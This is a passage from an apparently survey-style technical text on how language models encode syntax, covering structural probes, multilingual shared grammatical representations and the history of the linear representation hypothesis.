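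Such errors may come from the probe or from the model. Most edges in the training data join adjacent words, which may bias a probe towards linking nearby words. Diego-Simón and colleagues also consider that the models may encode syntax on a curved surface that a linear map distorts, or may fail to infer the structure. Their experiments do not distinguish these possibilities.

To predict which edges the polar probe would find, a classifier trained on distance, depth and the predictability of the words relied mainly on distance and depth.

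### Which relations are hard to recover

Vigneaux and colleagues obtained the figure of 74% for differences between grammatical relations from a regression with three predictors. For BERT-base, it gives

share of edges recovered ≈ 1.045 − 0.252*μ* + 0.163*σ* − 0.082*H*.

*μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of the logarithm of the linear distance between the two words, and *H* measures how varied the relation's head words are.

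Doubling every distance adds 0.69 to *μ* and leaves *σ* unchanged, so the predicted share falls by 17 percentage points. In GPT-J, where the coefficient is −0.193, the share falls by 13 points. The positive coefficient on *σ* makes sense because, for a given average, relations with more widely spread distances usually have more short edges, which are easier to recover.

The variety of the heads is an entropy that takes similarity into account:

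*H* = −Σ<sub>*x*</sub> *p*(*x*) log<sub>2</sub> Σ<sub>*y*</sub> *Z*(*x*, *y*) *p*(*y*),

where *p*(*x*) is the share of the relation's edges that have *x* as their head, and *Z*(*x*, *y*) is the cosine similarity between static vectors of two words, with negative values set to zero. Four equally common heads with perpendicular vectors give 2 bits. If every pair of them has a similarity of 0.5, *H* is only 0.68 bits. Each additional bit lowers recovery by about 8 points in BERT-base and 7 in GPT-J.

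All three coefficients had the same sign in all five models, and the formula explained 61% to 75% of the variance. Replacing the static vectors with BERT's own averaged vectors hardly changed the result. The variety of the dependents had no similar effect. Vigneaux and colleagues suggest that a model has to find the head from the dependent, which is harder if the possible heads are scattered across the space.

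They interpret the effect as a limit on abstraction, since an abstract relation should hold equally well for any suitable words. However, the probe has only one matrix for all relations, so a relation with varied heads may be harder to fit even if the model treats all those heads alike.

As a check, they repeated the analysis on the model trained with shuffled words. The coefficient for distance almost vanished and the other two changed sign, so the treebank alone does not produce the pattern. But the probe had recovered practically no syntax from that model, so the formula had almost no accuracy to explain.

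Long edges are harder for the probe to recover on average, but the effect of length varies by relation. In "I think he needs cookies", for example, the clause "he needs cookies" is a complement of "think". One in ten such edges spans 17 words or more, yet BERT's accuracy on this relation hardly falls with distance.

### A test against a rival theory of syntax

A probe trained on dependency trees might also pick up structure that those trees leave out. Chen and Chin looked for phases. In Noam Chomsky's Minimalist Program, these are the stages in which the grammar builds a sentence, each largely closed to later operations once it is complete. Chen and Chin compared 1,000 sets of three questions like the ones in this table. In their analysis, the second subject and the verb after it are always one edge apart.

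| Question | Words compared | Change in the probe's distance |
|---|---|---|
| What did she see him eat? | him, eat | (baseline) |
| What did she expect him to eat? | him, eat | 0.08 to 0.31 longer |
| What did she think he ate? | he, ate | 0.10 to 0.29 shorter |

The ranges span the median changes for the 13 models, and the baseline distance is about 2 to 3. The extra word "to" could explain the longer distance but not the shorter one, since the two words are adjacent in both "him eat" and "he ate". Chen and Chin argue that "he" and "ate" are closer because a completed phase contains both.

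A combination of simpler causes could produce the same pattern. "To" may push the words apart in the second question, while a subject followed by a tensed verb, as in "he ate", may be the most common construction in the probe's training data. To rule out these effects, the researchers left the words unchanged and replaced only the main verb's vector with one from another question. Replacing the vector for "expect" with the one for "think" should bring "him" and "eat" closer together and move "him" away from "what". The reverse replacement should do the opposite. All four changes went in the predicted direction in 8 of the 13 models.

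The main verb's vector therefore influences the distances between later words. That still doesn't show that phases are the cause, because a model that expects a tensed clause might represent "him" and "eat" more like a typical subject and verb. The theory also doesn't determine the sign of the effect. The subject and verb in the third question share a phase, but a phase boundary also separates them, and either influence could be stronger.

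A further control weakens the result. When the second and third questions both used "expect" as the main verb, the distance was still longer in the second question in all 13 models. But in four models, the distance in the third question was no longer shorter than the baseline, so the reversal that the argument relies on disappeared.

The tree distances depend on the grammatical analysis. Chen and Chin checked them with an automatic parser, but they acknowledge another analysis in which "him" attaches to "expect" and is therefore two edges from "eat". If the training treebank follows that analysis, the probe would have learned the longer distance directly from the treebank. The experiment is better evidence that the probe's distances reflect clause type than that they reflect phases.

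### Do better trees go with better grammar?

Agarwal and colleagues tested whether the recovered trees are related to a model's grammatical behaviour. They used BLiMP, a benchmark of sentence pairs such as "The prints of every vase aggravate Nina" and the same sentence with "aggravates". A model is correct if it assigns the grammatical sentence the higher probability. They grouped BLiMP's 67 sets of 1,000 pairs into 13 grammatical phenomena.

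For each model, they trained the structural probe, Limisiewicz and Mareček's orthogonal version of it, and a probe that picks each word's head. They also trained a control probe to predict the distance between the static vectors of two words with the same part of speech, which requires no knowledge of sentence structure. They then applied the probes to BLiMP's grammatical sentences and used the scores to predict BLiMP accuracy across the 32 models.

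| Probe used as predictor | Slope | *p*-value | Adjusted *R*² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural probe | 0.133 | 0.117 | 0.049 |
| Orthogonal probe | 0.127 | 0.157 | 0.035 |
| Head-word probe | 0.000 | 0.998 | −0.033 |
| Control, structural probe's best layer | 0.127 | 0.165 | 0.032 |
| Control, head-word probe's best layer | 0.043 | 0.031 | 0.117 |

Adjusted *R*² is the share of variance explained, corrected for what a useless predictor would explain by chance, so it can be negative. None of the three syntax probes significantly predicted BLiMP accuracy. The only significant predictor was a control probe, and its effect was small.

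Among the individual phenomena, the structural and orthogonal probes significantly predicted accuracy only on anaphor agreement, which concerns words like "himself" and "herself". The control probe significantly predicted accuracy on irregular word forms. Because a probe without syntax can also produce a significant result, Agarwal and colleagues advise caution about the anaphor result.

### Could a narrow range hide a relation?

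A lack of statistical significance does not rule out a relation. The structural probe's slope implies that a UUAS 10 points higher goes with a BLiMP score 1.3 points higher. The slope's 95% confidence interval, calculated from the slope and its *p*-value, is about −0.04 to 0.30, so the true difference in BLiMP score could be as large as 3 points.

The adjusted *R*² corresponds to a correlation of 0.28. With 32 models, a correlation has to exceed 0.35 to be significant, and the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of about 0.48.

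A narrow range of scores lowers the correlation further. If *r* is the correlation in the sample, and a broader set of models had *u* times the spread in UUAS with the same slope and scatter, its correlation would be

*r*′ = *ur* / √(1 − *r*² + *u*²*r*²).

For *r* = 0.28 and *u* = 2, this gives about 0.51. Including weaker models could therefore reveal a relation that is hard to see among good ones. Agarwal and colleagues say that BLiMP accuracy varies too little for the head-word probe to predict it.

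Differences in scoring method add noise to the comparison. Decoder-only models assign a sentence a probability directly, whereas the other models need a substitute score, computed by masking one word at a time. Three of the encoders are ELECTRA models, which were trained to detect replaced words instead of predicting missing ones, so their scores may not be comparable. The regression therefore does not rule out a modest relation, but it shows that UUAS is a poor guide to which of these models has better grammar.

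### Single edges and single sentences

Agarwal and colleagues also looked at four difficult BLiMP sets. Models differed widely on these sets, both in BLiMP accuracy and in how often the probe found the relevant edge, so a narrow range of scores is not a problem there. In "The prints of every vase aggravate Nina", for example, the relevant edge joins "prints" to "aggravate". In three of the four sets, whether the probe found the edge matched whether the model chose the right sentence in only 40% to 60% of cases for most models.

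These percentages are hard to interpret without the success rates of the probe and the model. Suppose the probe finds the edge in 80% of sentences and the model gets 50% of pairs right. If their successes were unrelated, they would agree 50% of the time. Even if the model succeeded only where the probe found the edge, they would agree only 70% of the time. A measure of association that accounts for the success rates would be more informative.

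Timing is a further problem in decoder-only models. The model computes the probability of "aggravate" from the vector at "vase", before processing the verb. The probe needs the verb's own vector, which does not exist until afterwards, so the edge the probe finds can't have influenced the choice between "aggravate" and "aggravates". A fairer test would look for a link to "prints" in the vector at "vase".

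The objection does not apply to the two sets about questions. In "Ann knows what Ben bought", a model can link "what" to "bought" before it predicts the end of the sentence. With "that" in place of "what", the sentence would need an object after "bought".

Comparing sentences within each model also revealed little relation between UUAS and correct judgements. Only 8 of the 67 sets had significantly higher UUAS for correctly judged pairs in at least five models. This comparison avoids differences between models, but UUAS still counts every edge in a sentence equally, although perhaps only one is relevant to the judgement. A weak relation is also less surprising if, as *Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) argues, a high decoding score shows only that information is available and not how much it shapes the representation.

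Changing how a model handles syntax may be more informative than comparing different models. *Gated Tree Cross-Attention for Checkpoint-Compatible Syntax Injection in Decoder-Only LLMs* (2026) reports that adding syntactic structure to Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B raised UUAS, mainly in the lower and upper layers. The models also improved on two tests of grammatical acceptability, BLiMP and CoLA. However, structural probes may simply detect the structure that the method added, so the higher UUAS does not show that the recovered tree caused the better judgements.

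### A direction for grammaticality

A model's vectors can also be probed for grammatical knowledge without recovering a tree. In *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, Li and Kim (2026) searched 25 decoder-only models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters for a single direction that separates grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. For each group of sentences, they averaged the final-layer vectors at the closing punctuation mark, and they used the difference between the two averages as the direction.

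They fitted the direction to example sentences from linguistics papers and a textbook, then tested it on BLiMP. It worked on 13% of the 67 sets in the smallest model and 94% in Qwen3 14B. Their criterion for success was lenient, since accuracy only had to be 5 points higher than with shuffled labels.

The direction might have reflected how probable a sentence is rather than whether it is grammatical. To test this, Li and Kim fitted it to improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones. Accuracy fell by at most 3.2 points in any model. Directions fitted to one BLiMP set also worked on other sets in 56% of cases, compared with 11% for sentences that differed in properties such as plausibility or truth.

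Grammaticality can therefore have its own direction, unlike tree distance. But the vector at the closing punctuation mark comes after the words whose probabilities BLiMP compares, so it can't have influenced those probabilities. Li and Kim also found the signal at the first word that makes a sentence ungrammatical. There it could affect later predictions, and an intervention at that word could test whether it does.

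## Syntax shared across languages

Multilingual BERT has the same design as BERT-base, but its training text covers 104 languages. It uses one set of weights for all of them, so it could represent grammar the same way in every language or use a separate part of its space for each. Chi, Hewitt and Manning (2020), in *Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT*, used the structural probe to find out which it does.

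### Testing a probe on another language

They worked with Arabic, Chinese, Czech, English, Farsi, Finnish, French, German, Indonesian, Latvian and Spanish. For each language, they trained a structural probe on trees in the Universal Dependencies format. They then applied the probe's matrix to vectors from another language, drew the minimum spanning trees and compared them with that language's treebank. This can work only if the directions the probe learned for one language also encode syntax in the other.

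One baseline is the left-to-right chain. The other keeps multilingual BERT's trained input vectors but gives all the layers above them random weights.

| Probe trained on | Average UUAS | Average distance correlation | UUAS, French | UUAS, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test language | 76.8 | 0.82 | 81.3 | 66.3 |
| All eleven languages | 74.1 | 0.80 | 80.3 | 57.8 |
| The ten other languages | 70.4 | 0.79 | 76.4 | 51.3 |
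| Best single other language | 68.5 | 0.78 | 74.3 | 51.1 |
| Baseline: random layers | 52.9 | 0.65 | 61.2 | 41.1 |
| Baseline: left-to-right chain | 47.9 | 0.55 | 46.4 | 44.2 |

A probe trained on the ten other languages achieves about 70% of the same-language probe's gain over the stronger baseline. The probe trained on all eleven does better, but its result is weaker evidence for a shared subspace because it could use some of its dimensions for only one language each.

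Transfer between single languages is less even. In 22 of the 110 pairs, UUAS falls below the stronger baseline. The Arabic probe, for example, scores 47.2 on English, while the baseline with random layers scores 57.4. The comparison favors the baseline, whose probe was presumably trained on English trees. The distance correlation falls below the baseline in only eight pairs, all of which include Chinese. Rough distances therefore transfer between languages more reliably than individual edges.

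Chi and colleagues also measured the average principal angle between the probes' subspaces, which ranges from 54° between French and Spanish to 62° between Czech and Chinese. They give no figure for random subspaces. If the subspaces had 128 dimensions, the size they used to compare layers, Aubrun's distribution would give random ones an average angle of about 69°. The languages' subspaces would then be closer to each other than random ones are, but far from identical.

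Transfer was also better between languages with closer subspaces, with a rank correlation of 0.78 for UUAS. According to a note in the appendix, the rankings include each language's match with itself, which ranks first for both closeness and transfer. Without these self-matches, the correlation would be about 0.71.

A probe might transfer between two languages only because their word order is similar. To check this, Chi and colleagues trained probes on languages that put adjectives before nouns and tested them on French, which uses both orders. The probes found 84% of the links to adjectives before the noun and 86% of those to adjectives after it. The order evidently didn't matter, but this is an easy case because an adjective usually stands next to its noun either way, and UUAS doesn't depend on which comes first.

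### Clusters of grammatical relations

The transferred probes recover trees without labels. To look for grammatical relations, Chi and colleagues subtracted each word's transformed vector from that of its head:

*v* = *B*(*h*<sub>head</sub> − *h*<sub>dependent</sub>).

Training pushes the length of every such vector towards 1 but uses no relation labels, so it does not push the vectors of two subjects to be similar. Chi and colleagues used 32-dimensional probes and plotted the vectors with t-SNE, a method similar to UMAP.

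In a plot of 100,000 vectors from all eleven languages, edges with the same Universal Dependencies label mostly fell into clusters that mixed languages. Spanish relations also formed clusters under a probe never trained on Spanish. With random layers, the vectors grouped mainly by particular words, and English and French vectors hardly overlapped.

The clusters did not copy the labels exactly:

| Words | Universal Dependencies | Clusters |
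|---|---|---|
| Adjectives | One relation | Split by position before or after the noun |
| Determiners | One relation | Split into definite articles, indefinite articles, possessives and demonstratives |
| Direct and indirect objects | Two relations | Together |
| Negation words such as "not" | Same relation as other adverbs | Separate |
| Phrases of time, place and the like | Own relation | With subjects near the start of a sentence, otherwise with objects |

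Chi and colleagues judged by eye how well the clusters matched the labels and did not calculate the agreement. They saw no significant trends when they replaced t-SNE with a linear projection onto the two dimensions of greatest variance. This result is weak evidence against the clusters, because relations with perpendicular directions would each need their own dimension, and a plane has only two.

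If all the vectors for a relation have length 1 and lie close together, they point in nearly the same direction. The finding therefore came close, four years before the polar probe, to the claim that grammatical relations have directions. But a t-SNE plot can't show how closely the vectors line up, and Diego-Simón and colleagues later found only moderate alignment after applying a structural probe.

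Some clusters may also reflect vocabulary rather than syntax. Many languages have a small set of articles with similar meanings, so "the" and "la" could cluster together because they are translations of each other. The separation of subjects from objects is better evidence of shared syntax, because the same noun can be either.

### The contribution of the annotation scheme

All eleven treebanks follow the same annotation rules, which make the trees of different languages more alike. The rules attach function words to content words, so in "sleep in the house", "house" attaches directly to the verb, as does the Finnish word "talossa", which means "in the house". If the preposition were the head of its phrase, "house" would be two edges from the verb and "talossa" would still be one edge away. A probe trained on English would learn distances that fit Finnish less well.

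The common scheme can raise transfer scores, but it can't place the vectors of different languages in the same subspace. Transferring probes between languages on the network with random layers would be a useful control, but Chi and colleagues report only one score per language for that network. Without this control, we don't know how much of the transfer comes from similar trees and word order.

The clusters depend less on the Universal Dependencies scheme, since the probe was trained without its labels and the clusters differ from them in several places. The vectors also contain distinctions that the scheme leaves out, such as the differences between clause types that Chen and Chin found in English. Transfer supports a shared geometry of syntax, but it doesn't show that Universal Dependencies describes that geometry best, because a probe trained on another consistently applied scheme might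 transfer just as well.

### Language offsets and shared axes

Languages can share syntactic directions even if their vectors lie in different places. In *The Geometry of Multilingual Language Model Representations*, Chang, Tu and Bergen (2022) studied 88 languages in XLM-R, an encoder trained on 100. For each language, they computed the mean of its vectors and the directions in which the vectors vary most.

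Chang and colleagues found that the mean representation differs between languages, but the variation around the mean is similar. In layers 6 to 11, the average difference in this variation between two languages was no more than the difference produced by rotating one language's representations by 5°.

Each language's mean vector also affects which tokens XLM-R predicts. Chang and colleagues shifted vectors from one language's mean to another's and confined them to the second language's subspace. The share of predicted tokens from the second language's vocabulary rose from 10% to 47%, and the first language's share fell from 75% to 21%.

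Such offsets cancel out in the structural probe's distances, so a probe can move between languages without any correction for their means.

Chang and colleagues also found axes that separate nouns, verbs and adjectives in the same way across languages, and others that encode a token's position in the text. They judged this from plots. Position accounts for some of the directions of greatest variance, and XLM-R encodes it identically for every language at the input, so part of the overall similarity comes from position rather than grammar. The sample may also inflate the similarity, since 52 of the 88 languages are Indo-European and only two are African.

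Limisiewicz and Mareček (2021), in *Examining Cross-lingual Contextual Embeddings with Orthogonal Structural Probes*, tested how sharing a probe's parameters across languages affects its predictions of syntax. Languages can share the probe's rotation, its scaling factors or both. They trained it on multilingual BERT separately for each language, then with shared scaling factors but a separate rotation per language, and then with both shared. The table gives the correlation between predicted and true distances, and how much sharing changes it. Lexical distance again means distance in a wordnet's hierarchy.

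| Language | Syntax, separate probes | Change with own rotation | Change with everything shared | Lexical distance, change with everything shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.812 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −0.038 |
| Finnish | 0.788 | +0.001 | 0.000 | −0.043 |
| French | 0.856 | −0.002 | −0.006 | −0.013 |
| Slovene | 0.857 | +0.001 | −0.006 | −0.042 |
| Spanish | 0.858 | −0.001 | −0.007 | −0.025 |
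| Indonesian | 0.841 | −0.003 | −0.013 | −0.051 |
| Arabic | 0.838 | −0.001 | −0.027 | +0.025 |
| Basque | 0.769 | +0.001 | −0.032 | −0.063 |
| Chinese | 0.830 | 0.000 | −0.039 | −0.014 |

Sharing everything across languages causes little loss for syntax, and the loss depends more on a language's similarity to English than on the amount of Wikipedia text in it. The average loss is twice as large for lexical distance, and it varies differently across languages. Chinese has the largest loss for syntax but one of the smallest for lexical distance. Syntax is therefore shared more than lexical structure, though differences between the languages' wordnets may explain some of this.

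When each language has its own rotation but all share the same stretching factors, the probe does as well as separate probes for each language. Limisiewicz and Mareček conclude that the representations are isomorphic, meaning that a rotation maps one language's onto another's. But the test is weaker than that, because the directions are fitted freely for each language and only the stretching factors have to match. Performance drops only slightly when languages share the whole probe, which is stronger evidence of common directions. So are the results on unseen languages, where probes trained on eight languages found the correct head for 53% of words in Chinese, 57% in Arabic and 71% in Slovene.

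### Shared meaning in decoder-only models

In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) asked whether Llama 2 models, whose training text was about 90% English, use English internally. They used the logit lens, which treats a middle-layer vector as if it came from the last layer and converts it into word probabilities. For example, they prompted the models to translate the French word "fleur" into Chinese.

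In the 80-layer model, the first 40 layers favoured no sensible answer. From layer 41 to 70, the English word "flower" was more likely than its Chinese equivalent, which became the more likely word only in the last ten layers. Wendler and colleagues suggest that the middle layers represent concepts, and that these concepts lie closer to English words than to words in other languages. They do not conclude that the model translates into English first. Most of each vector in the middle layers lies in directions that hardly affect the word scores, so the logit lens can't detect what those directions encode.

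*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) supports this view with a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers approximated parts of the model with a large dictionary of sparse features and traced which features influenced an answer. They asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features they classed as multilingual, 20 were active in all three prompts, but only 10 were among the most influential in all three.

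They then replaced the model's features for opposites with features for synonyms, taken from an English prompt, and the model gave a suitable synonym in each language. When they replaced the features for "small" with those for "hot", it gave the opposite of "hot", and when they replaced the features that identify the language, it answered in the new language. The synonym edit required six times the features' normal strength, so it is better evidence of what the model can do with these features than of how it normally works. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) adds that the proportion of features shared between languages is more than twice as large in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model.

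These experiments concern the meanings of words. A model could have one concept of smallness for all languages and still process each language's syntax separately.

### Shared grammatical features

In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) looked for shared grammar in an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and in Aya 23, a model of the same size built for 23 languages. For each language and concept, such as plural, past tense or feminine gender, they trained a probe on vectors summed over whole sentences. They then trained sparse autoencoders and identified the 32 features that most influenced each probe.

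The overlap between languages reached 50% for some concepts, meaning that two languages shared about 21 of their 32 features. Random sets would share almost none, because the dictionary has more than 22,000 features. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages with grammatical gender.

Two things could inflate the overlap. The autoencoders were trained mostly on English text, so their dictionaries may lack features specific to other languages, although they reconstructed text in those languages well. And a probe for "plural" only has to detect that a sentence mentions several things, which is partly a matter of meaning. Gender is a better test because nouns with the same meaning often differ in gender across languages, but a gender feature might still respond mainly to mentions of men and women.

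Deleting every feature shared by at least two languages lowered the Llama probes' accuracy to 61%. Deleting only the most widely shared quarter of them lowered it to 64%. Some loss was inevitable because Brinkmann and colleagues had chosen the features for their influence on the probes, but the small difference between the two results shows that the most widely shared features accounted for most of the loss.

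They also changed single features while the model translated sentences between English, French, German and Turkish. This often changed the grammar of the translation, for example from present to past tense, usually without affecting other grammatical properties. For some concepts it often failed, and some features that strongly affected a probe had little effect on the translation.

### Moving a syntactic intervention between languages

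Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, tested syntax more directly. They used distributed alignment search to find a single direction that controls a grammatical choice in one language, and then swapped values along the same direction in another. They studied four decoder-only models with 1 to 3.4 billion parameters, 15 languages and three constructions:

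- the number of a verb, as in "The man near the cabinet is" and "The men near the cabinet are";
- the gender of a pronoun, as in "James lied because he" and "Mary lied because she";
- gaps in embedded questions, as in "I know what she saw".

In every model and construction, the swaps worked significantly better across languages than on control tasks, such as choosing between the unrelated words "dog" and "give". They also worked better between grammatically similar languages, a trend that was significant for all nine combinations of construction and word position. However, languages did not group neatly by family. Some worked well both as sources and as targets, and these tended to be the most similar to the rest of the sample.

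Boguraev and colleagues considered whether the directions merely match translations, since their sentences use equivalent words in every language. For verb number, a direction found with "is" and "are" also worked with "has" and "have", in the same language and in others. For gaps, the results of the same check were mostly not significantly better than those of the control with unrelated words. They also argued that a translation mechanism would not depend on grammatical similarity. But they found that grammatically similar languages also share more related words and more tokens, so matching translations could produce the same trend.

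Two of the constructions also involve meaning, since "men" refers to more people than "man" and the pronoun depends on a person's sex. Only the gap is purely structural, and Boguraev and colleagues tested it in seven languages, all Indo-European. Chinese, Japanese and Korean appear only in the pronoun task. The evidence for shared syntax in languages as distant as English and Chinese is therefore weaker than one might expect from the number of languages tested.

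The effect of distance between languages is also uncertain. Rahbar (2026), in *The Score Is Not the Structure*, trained probes for verb agreement in 17 languages on XGLM, a decoder-only model with 1.7 billion parameters. The probes transferred less well between more distant languages, with a correlation of −0.66. But the probes for Hindi, Urdu, Turkish and Arabic, which are among the languages most distant from the rest, did no better than chance even on the language they were trained on. Without these four languages, the correlation was −0.47, and its confidence interval included zero. The weak transfer to Chinese that Chi and colleagues found may have a similar cause, since Chinese also had the lowest score with its own probe.

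Rahbar also added each language's agreement direction to the model's vectors for the other languages. In 223 of 272 language pairs, this strengthened the model's preference for grammatical sentences more than adding random directions did. The advantage seemed to shrink as the distance between the languages grew. The *p*-value for this trend was 0.0006, but that calculation treats the pairs as independent, although they come from only 17 languages. A test that shuffled whole languages gave a *p*-value of 0.155.

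Boguraev and colleagues' regression partly avoids this problem by estimating how good each language is as a source and as a target. It still treats the remaining differences between pairs as independent, which they may not be for closely related languages. If the regression includes swaps within a single language, where the distance is zero and the direction works best, they would also make the trend look stronger. Both studies found that grammatical directions work across languages, but only one found clear evidence that they work better between similar languages.

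## How the BERT findings entered the linear representation hypothesis

The papers that named and defined the linear representation hypothesis barely mention the BERT findings, but several researchers worked on both topics, and both lines of work go back to an older discovery about word vectors. Citations and author lists document some of the influence, while other apparent links are based only on similar results.

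### The evidence behind the hypothesis

Elhage and colleagues began their 2022 paper with the results that had motivated them. One was Mikolov and colleagues' 2013 discovery of word analogies, such as the one between "king" and "queen". Most of the others came from research on images, which had found that similar analogies work in networks that generate pictures and that single neurons in image classifiers respond to curves or dogs' heads. The 57 references in the paper's original version include neither Hewitt and Manning nor Coenen and colleagues.

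Vision research also explains why researchers became interested in directions rather than neurons. According to *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity*, Szegedy and colleagues found in 2013 that single neurons in vision models seemed no easier to interpret than random combinations of neurons. Later researchers found neurons that respond to several unrelated things. Both observations make sense if a network stores its features along directions that do not line up with its neurons.

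Word analogies were weaker evidence than their fame suggests. Lee and colleagues report that GloVe's static vectors solved 75% of the analogies in one test but fewer than 30% in a larger, more varied one. Elhage and colleagues themselves cited a 2014 paper by Levy and Goldberg as a caveat.

*A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* attributes the subspace version of the hypothesis to a 2016 paper by Bolukbasi and colleagues, who had studied gender in static word vectors. It cites Ravfogel and colleagues' edits of relative clauses in BERT among the tests of this hypothesis. This citation links the hypothesis to BERT, but through these 2021 interventions, not the 2019 work on syntax trees or sense clusters.

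Park and colleagues cite both 2019 papers in a paragraph on the geometry of representations, together with the hyperbolic probe and Ethayarajh's work on anisotropy, and call their own work "largely orthogonal to these". For the hypothesis itself, they cite work by Mikolov, Arora, Elhage and their colleagues.

Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge credited Elhage and colleagues' paper as the inspiration for their early experiments with sparse autoencoders, which they described in a comment published with it. They had built artificial data from known features, and an autoencoder recovered features almost identical to the originals. Sparse autoencoders could instead have come out of the BERT work, since Yun and colleagues, who cited the clusters of word senses, had already learned a dictionary of directions from BERT in 2021.

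### Researchers who worked on both

Martin Wattenberg co-wrote both the 2019 paper on BERT's geometry and the 2022 paper on superposition. The second paper's contributions statement, which does not mention BERT, credits Wattenberg with a theoretical model of when superposition appears and with early work on how correlated features are arranged. Adam Pearce co-wrote the BERT paper and, later, the 2024 study that found a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet.

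Earlier work on linear representations may also have influenced the BERT paper. In 2018, a year before it appeared, co-authors Been Kim, Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas had already published a method that represents a human concept as a direction inside a neural network.

A clearer continuity runs through Evan Hernandez and Jacob Andreas, who had measured the small subspaces for grammatical categories in BERT. With Wattenberg and others, they later asked whether a linear map can turn a language model's vector for a subject into the vector for a related object, for example from a country to its capital. The map has the form

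*o* ≈ *Ws* + *b*,

where *s* is the subject's vector, *o* the object's vector, *W* a matrix and *b* a fixed vector. If *W* leaves every vector unchanged, the relation is just the step *b*, as in the analogy between "king" and "queen". A general *W* can use many dimensions at once, which makes it more like the structural probe's matrix than like a direction.

In Lee and colleagues' summary, such a map worked well for countries and capitals but not for companies and their chief executives, although the models had learned both relations. Like the work on syntax trees, this research examined how a network represents a relation between two things. The two lines of work share authors, so the researchers knew the BERT findings, but this doesn't prove that those findings led them to the later question.

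### Two surveys disagree

*Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues, 2025) surveys methods for reading and changing concepts inside a model. It lists syntax trees among the features that linear classifiers can recover, and cites this as support for the linear representation hypothesis, along with word analogies and results from vision.

Lee and colleagues leave Hewitt and Manning's work out of their main survey because it restricted its probe to be linear without testing linearity itself, but they acknowledge that such studies inspired later research on the hypothesis. Garg and colleagues give a third version of the history, in which the early empirical work consists of word analogies and the linear probes that Alain and Bengio introduced in 2016.

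| Work | Where it finds the roots or early evidence | What it does with the BERT findings |
|---|---|---|
| Elhage and colleagues, 2022 | Word analogies and vision research | Does not cite the two 2019 papers |
| Park and colleagues, 2023 | Word analogies | Cites them as a separate line of work |
| *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*, 2023 | Gender in word vectors | Cites later interventions on BERT |
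| Bartoszcze and colleagues, 2025 | Word analogies, probing and vision research | Counts syntax trees as support |
| Lee and colleagues, 2026 | Word analogies; the name from Elhage and colleagues | Discusses the trees only as background |

The surveys partly disagree because they select papers differently. Lee and colleagues searched for works that use the name "linear representation hypothesis". On Google Scholar they found 2 new papers in 2022, 11 in 2023, 149 in 2024 and 447 in 2025. Only three earlier papers used the phrase or a close variant, and they were about a mental number line, animal cognition and the classification of farms. This search could not have brought any 2019 paper into the survey, however influential. The counts show that the name spread after Elhage and colleagues used it, but the idea is older.

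Lee and colleagues are closer to the truth than Bartoszcze and colleagues about what the tree result proves. The structural probe is not a classifier, and Hewitt and Manning did not compare linear with non-linear representations. Bartoszcze and colleagues also mistakenly cite a model trained on the board game Othello as evidence of highly non-linear representations, although Neel Nanda had found a linear representation of the board in that model two years earlier.

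However, the definition that Lee and colleagues propose does not exclude tree distance. It asks only that a linear map predict the feature within a stated tolerance, and it leaves the measure of error open. Let *h* be the difference between two word vectors, and measure the error as

| *d*<sub>*T*</sub> − ‖*Wh*‖² |,

where *d*<sub>*T*</sub> is the tree distance. This is exactly the structural probe, so tree distance is linearly represented if the tolerance is generous enough. The squaring has moved into the measure of error, where the definition sets no limits.

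No linear map could succeed if *Wh* + *b* had to equal the distance itself. Swapping the two words turns *h* into −*h* but leaves the distance unchanged, so *Wh* would have to equal −*Wh* and therefore be zero. The map would then predict the same distance *b* for every pair. Whether the tree counts as a linear feature therefore depends on where one applies the squaring.

### From a subspace to a direction

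Concluding that the model's features are directions because a linear map recovers the tree requires several further assumptions. The first is that a subspace containing the tree consists of meaningful directions.

The structural probe cannot identify such directions, because rotating its output changes every row of its matrix without changing the distances it computes. Elhage and colleagues describe a similar freedom to rotate a network's own word embeddings, so singling out a direction requires other evidence, such as the contrast between "man" and "woman".

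There is such evidence for some syntactic properties. A single dimension predicts a word's depth in the syntax tree almost as well as 137 dimensions, and the polar probe found partly consistent directions for grammatical relations. The distance between two words in the tree needs more than one dimension. Even a property of single words may need more than one, as when a word has three senses that are equally distant from each other.

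### From the annotator's label to the model's feature

A probe predicts labels that people have chosen, and the network may divide up the same information differently. The best-documented example is a small GPT model that Wattenberg and other researchers trained to predict legal moves in Othello. A probe with one hidden layer could predict whether each square was empty, black or white, and edits made through this probe changed which moves the model predicted as legal. Linear probes did much worse, with 62% to 75% accuracy according to Lee and colleagues. The model apparently used a feature that it did not represent linearly.

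Nanda writes in another comment published with the superposition paper that Chris Olah, who co-wrote the paper, suggested the model might linearly represent a different set of features. Nanda then found that the model represents whether a stone belongs to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent. With these labels, a linear probe reached 99% accuracy. Adding the probe's directions to the vectors changed the board that the model represented, and the model then made moves that were legal on the new board.

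The change of labels matters because the model plays both black and white. A black stone is "mine" on black's turn and "theirs" on white's. Recovering a stone's colour therefore requires combining its owner ("mine" or "theirs") with whose turn it is, and no weighted sum of the two gives the colour.

Olah made the prediction before the result was known, and it went against the evidence available at the time. The result is therefore less open to the objection that one can save the hypothesis from any exception by choosing new features afterwards. It is better support than another successful linear probe would have been, though it concerns only one small model with a simple task.

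Labels and features also differ in syntax. In a treebank, an adjective has the same relation to its noun whether it comes before or after it, but the clusters in multilingual BERT separate the two positions. A high score for a treebank's labels shows that they can be computed from the vectors, perhaps from finer distinctions that BERT makes for its own task. A linear probe may also score low only because the labels were badly chosen.

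### From decodable to used

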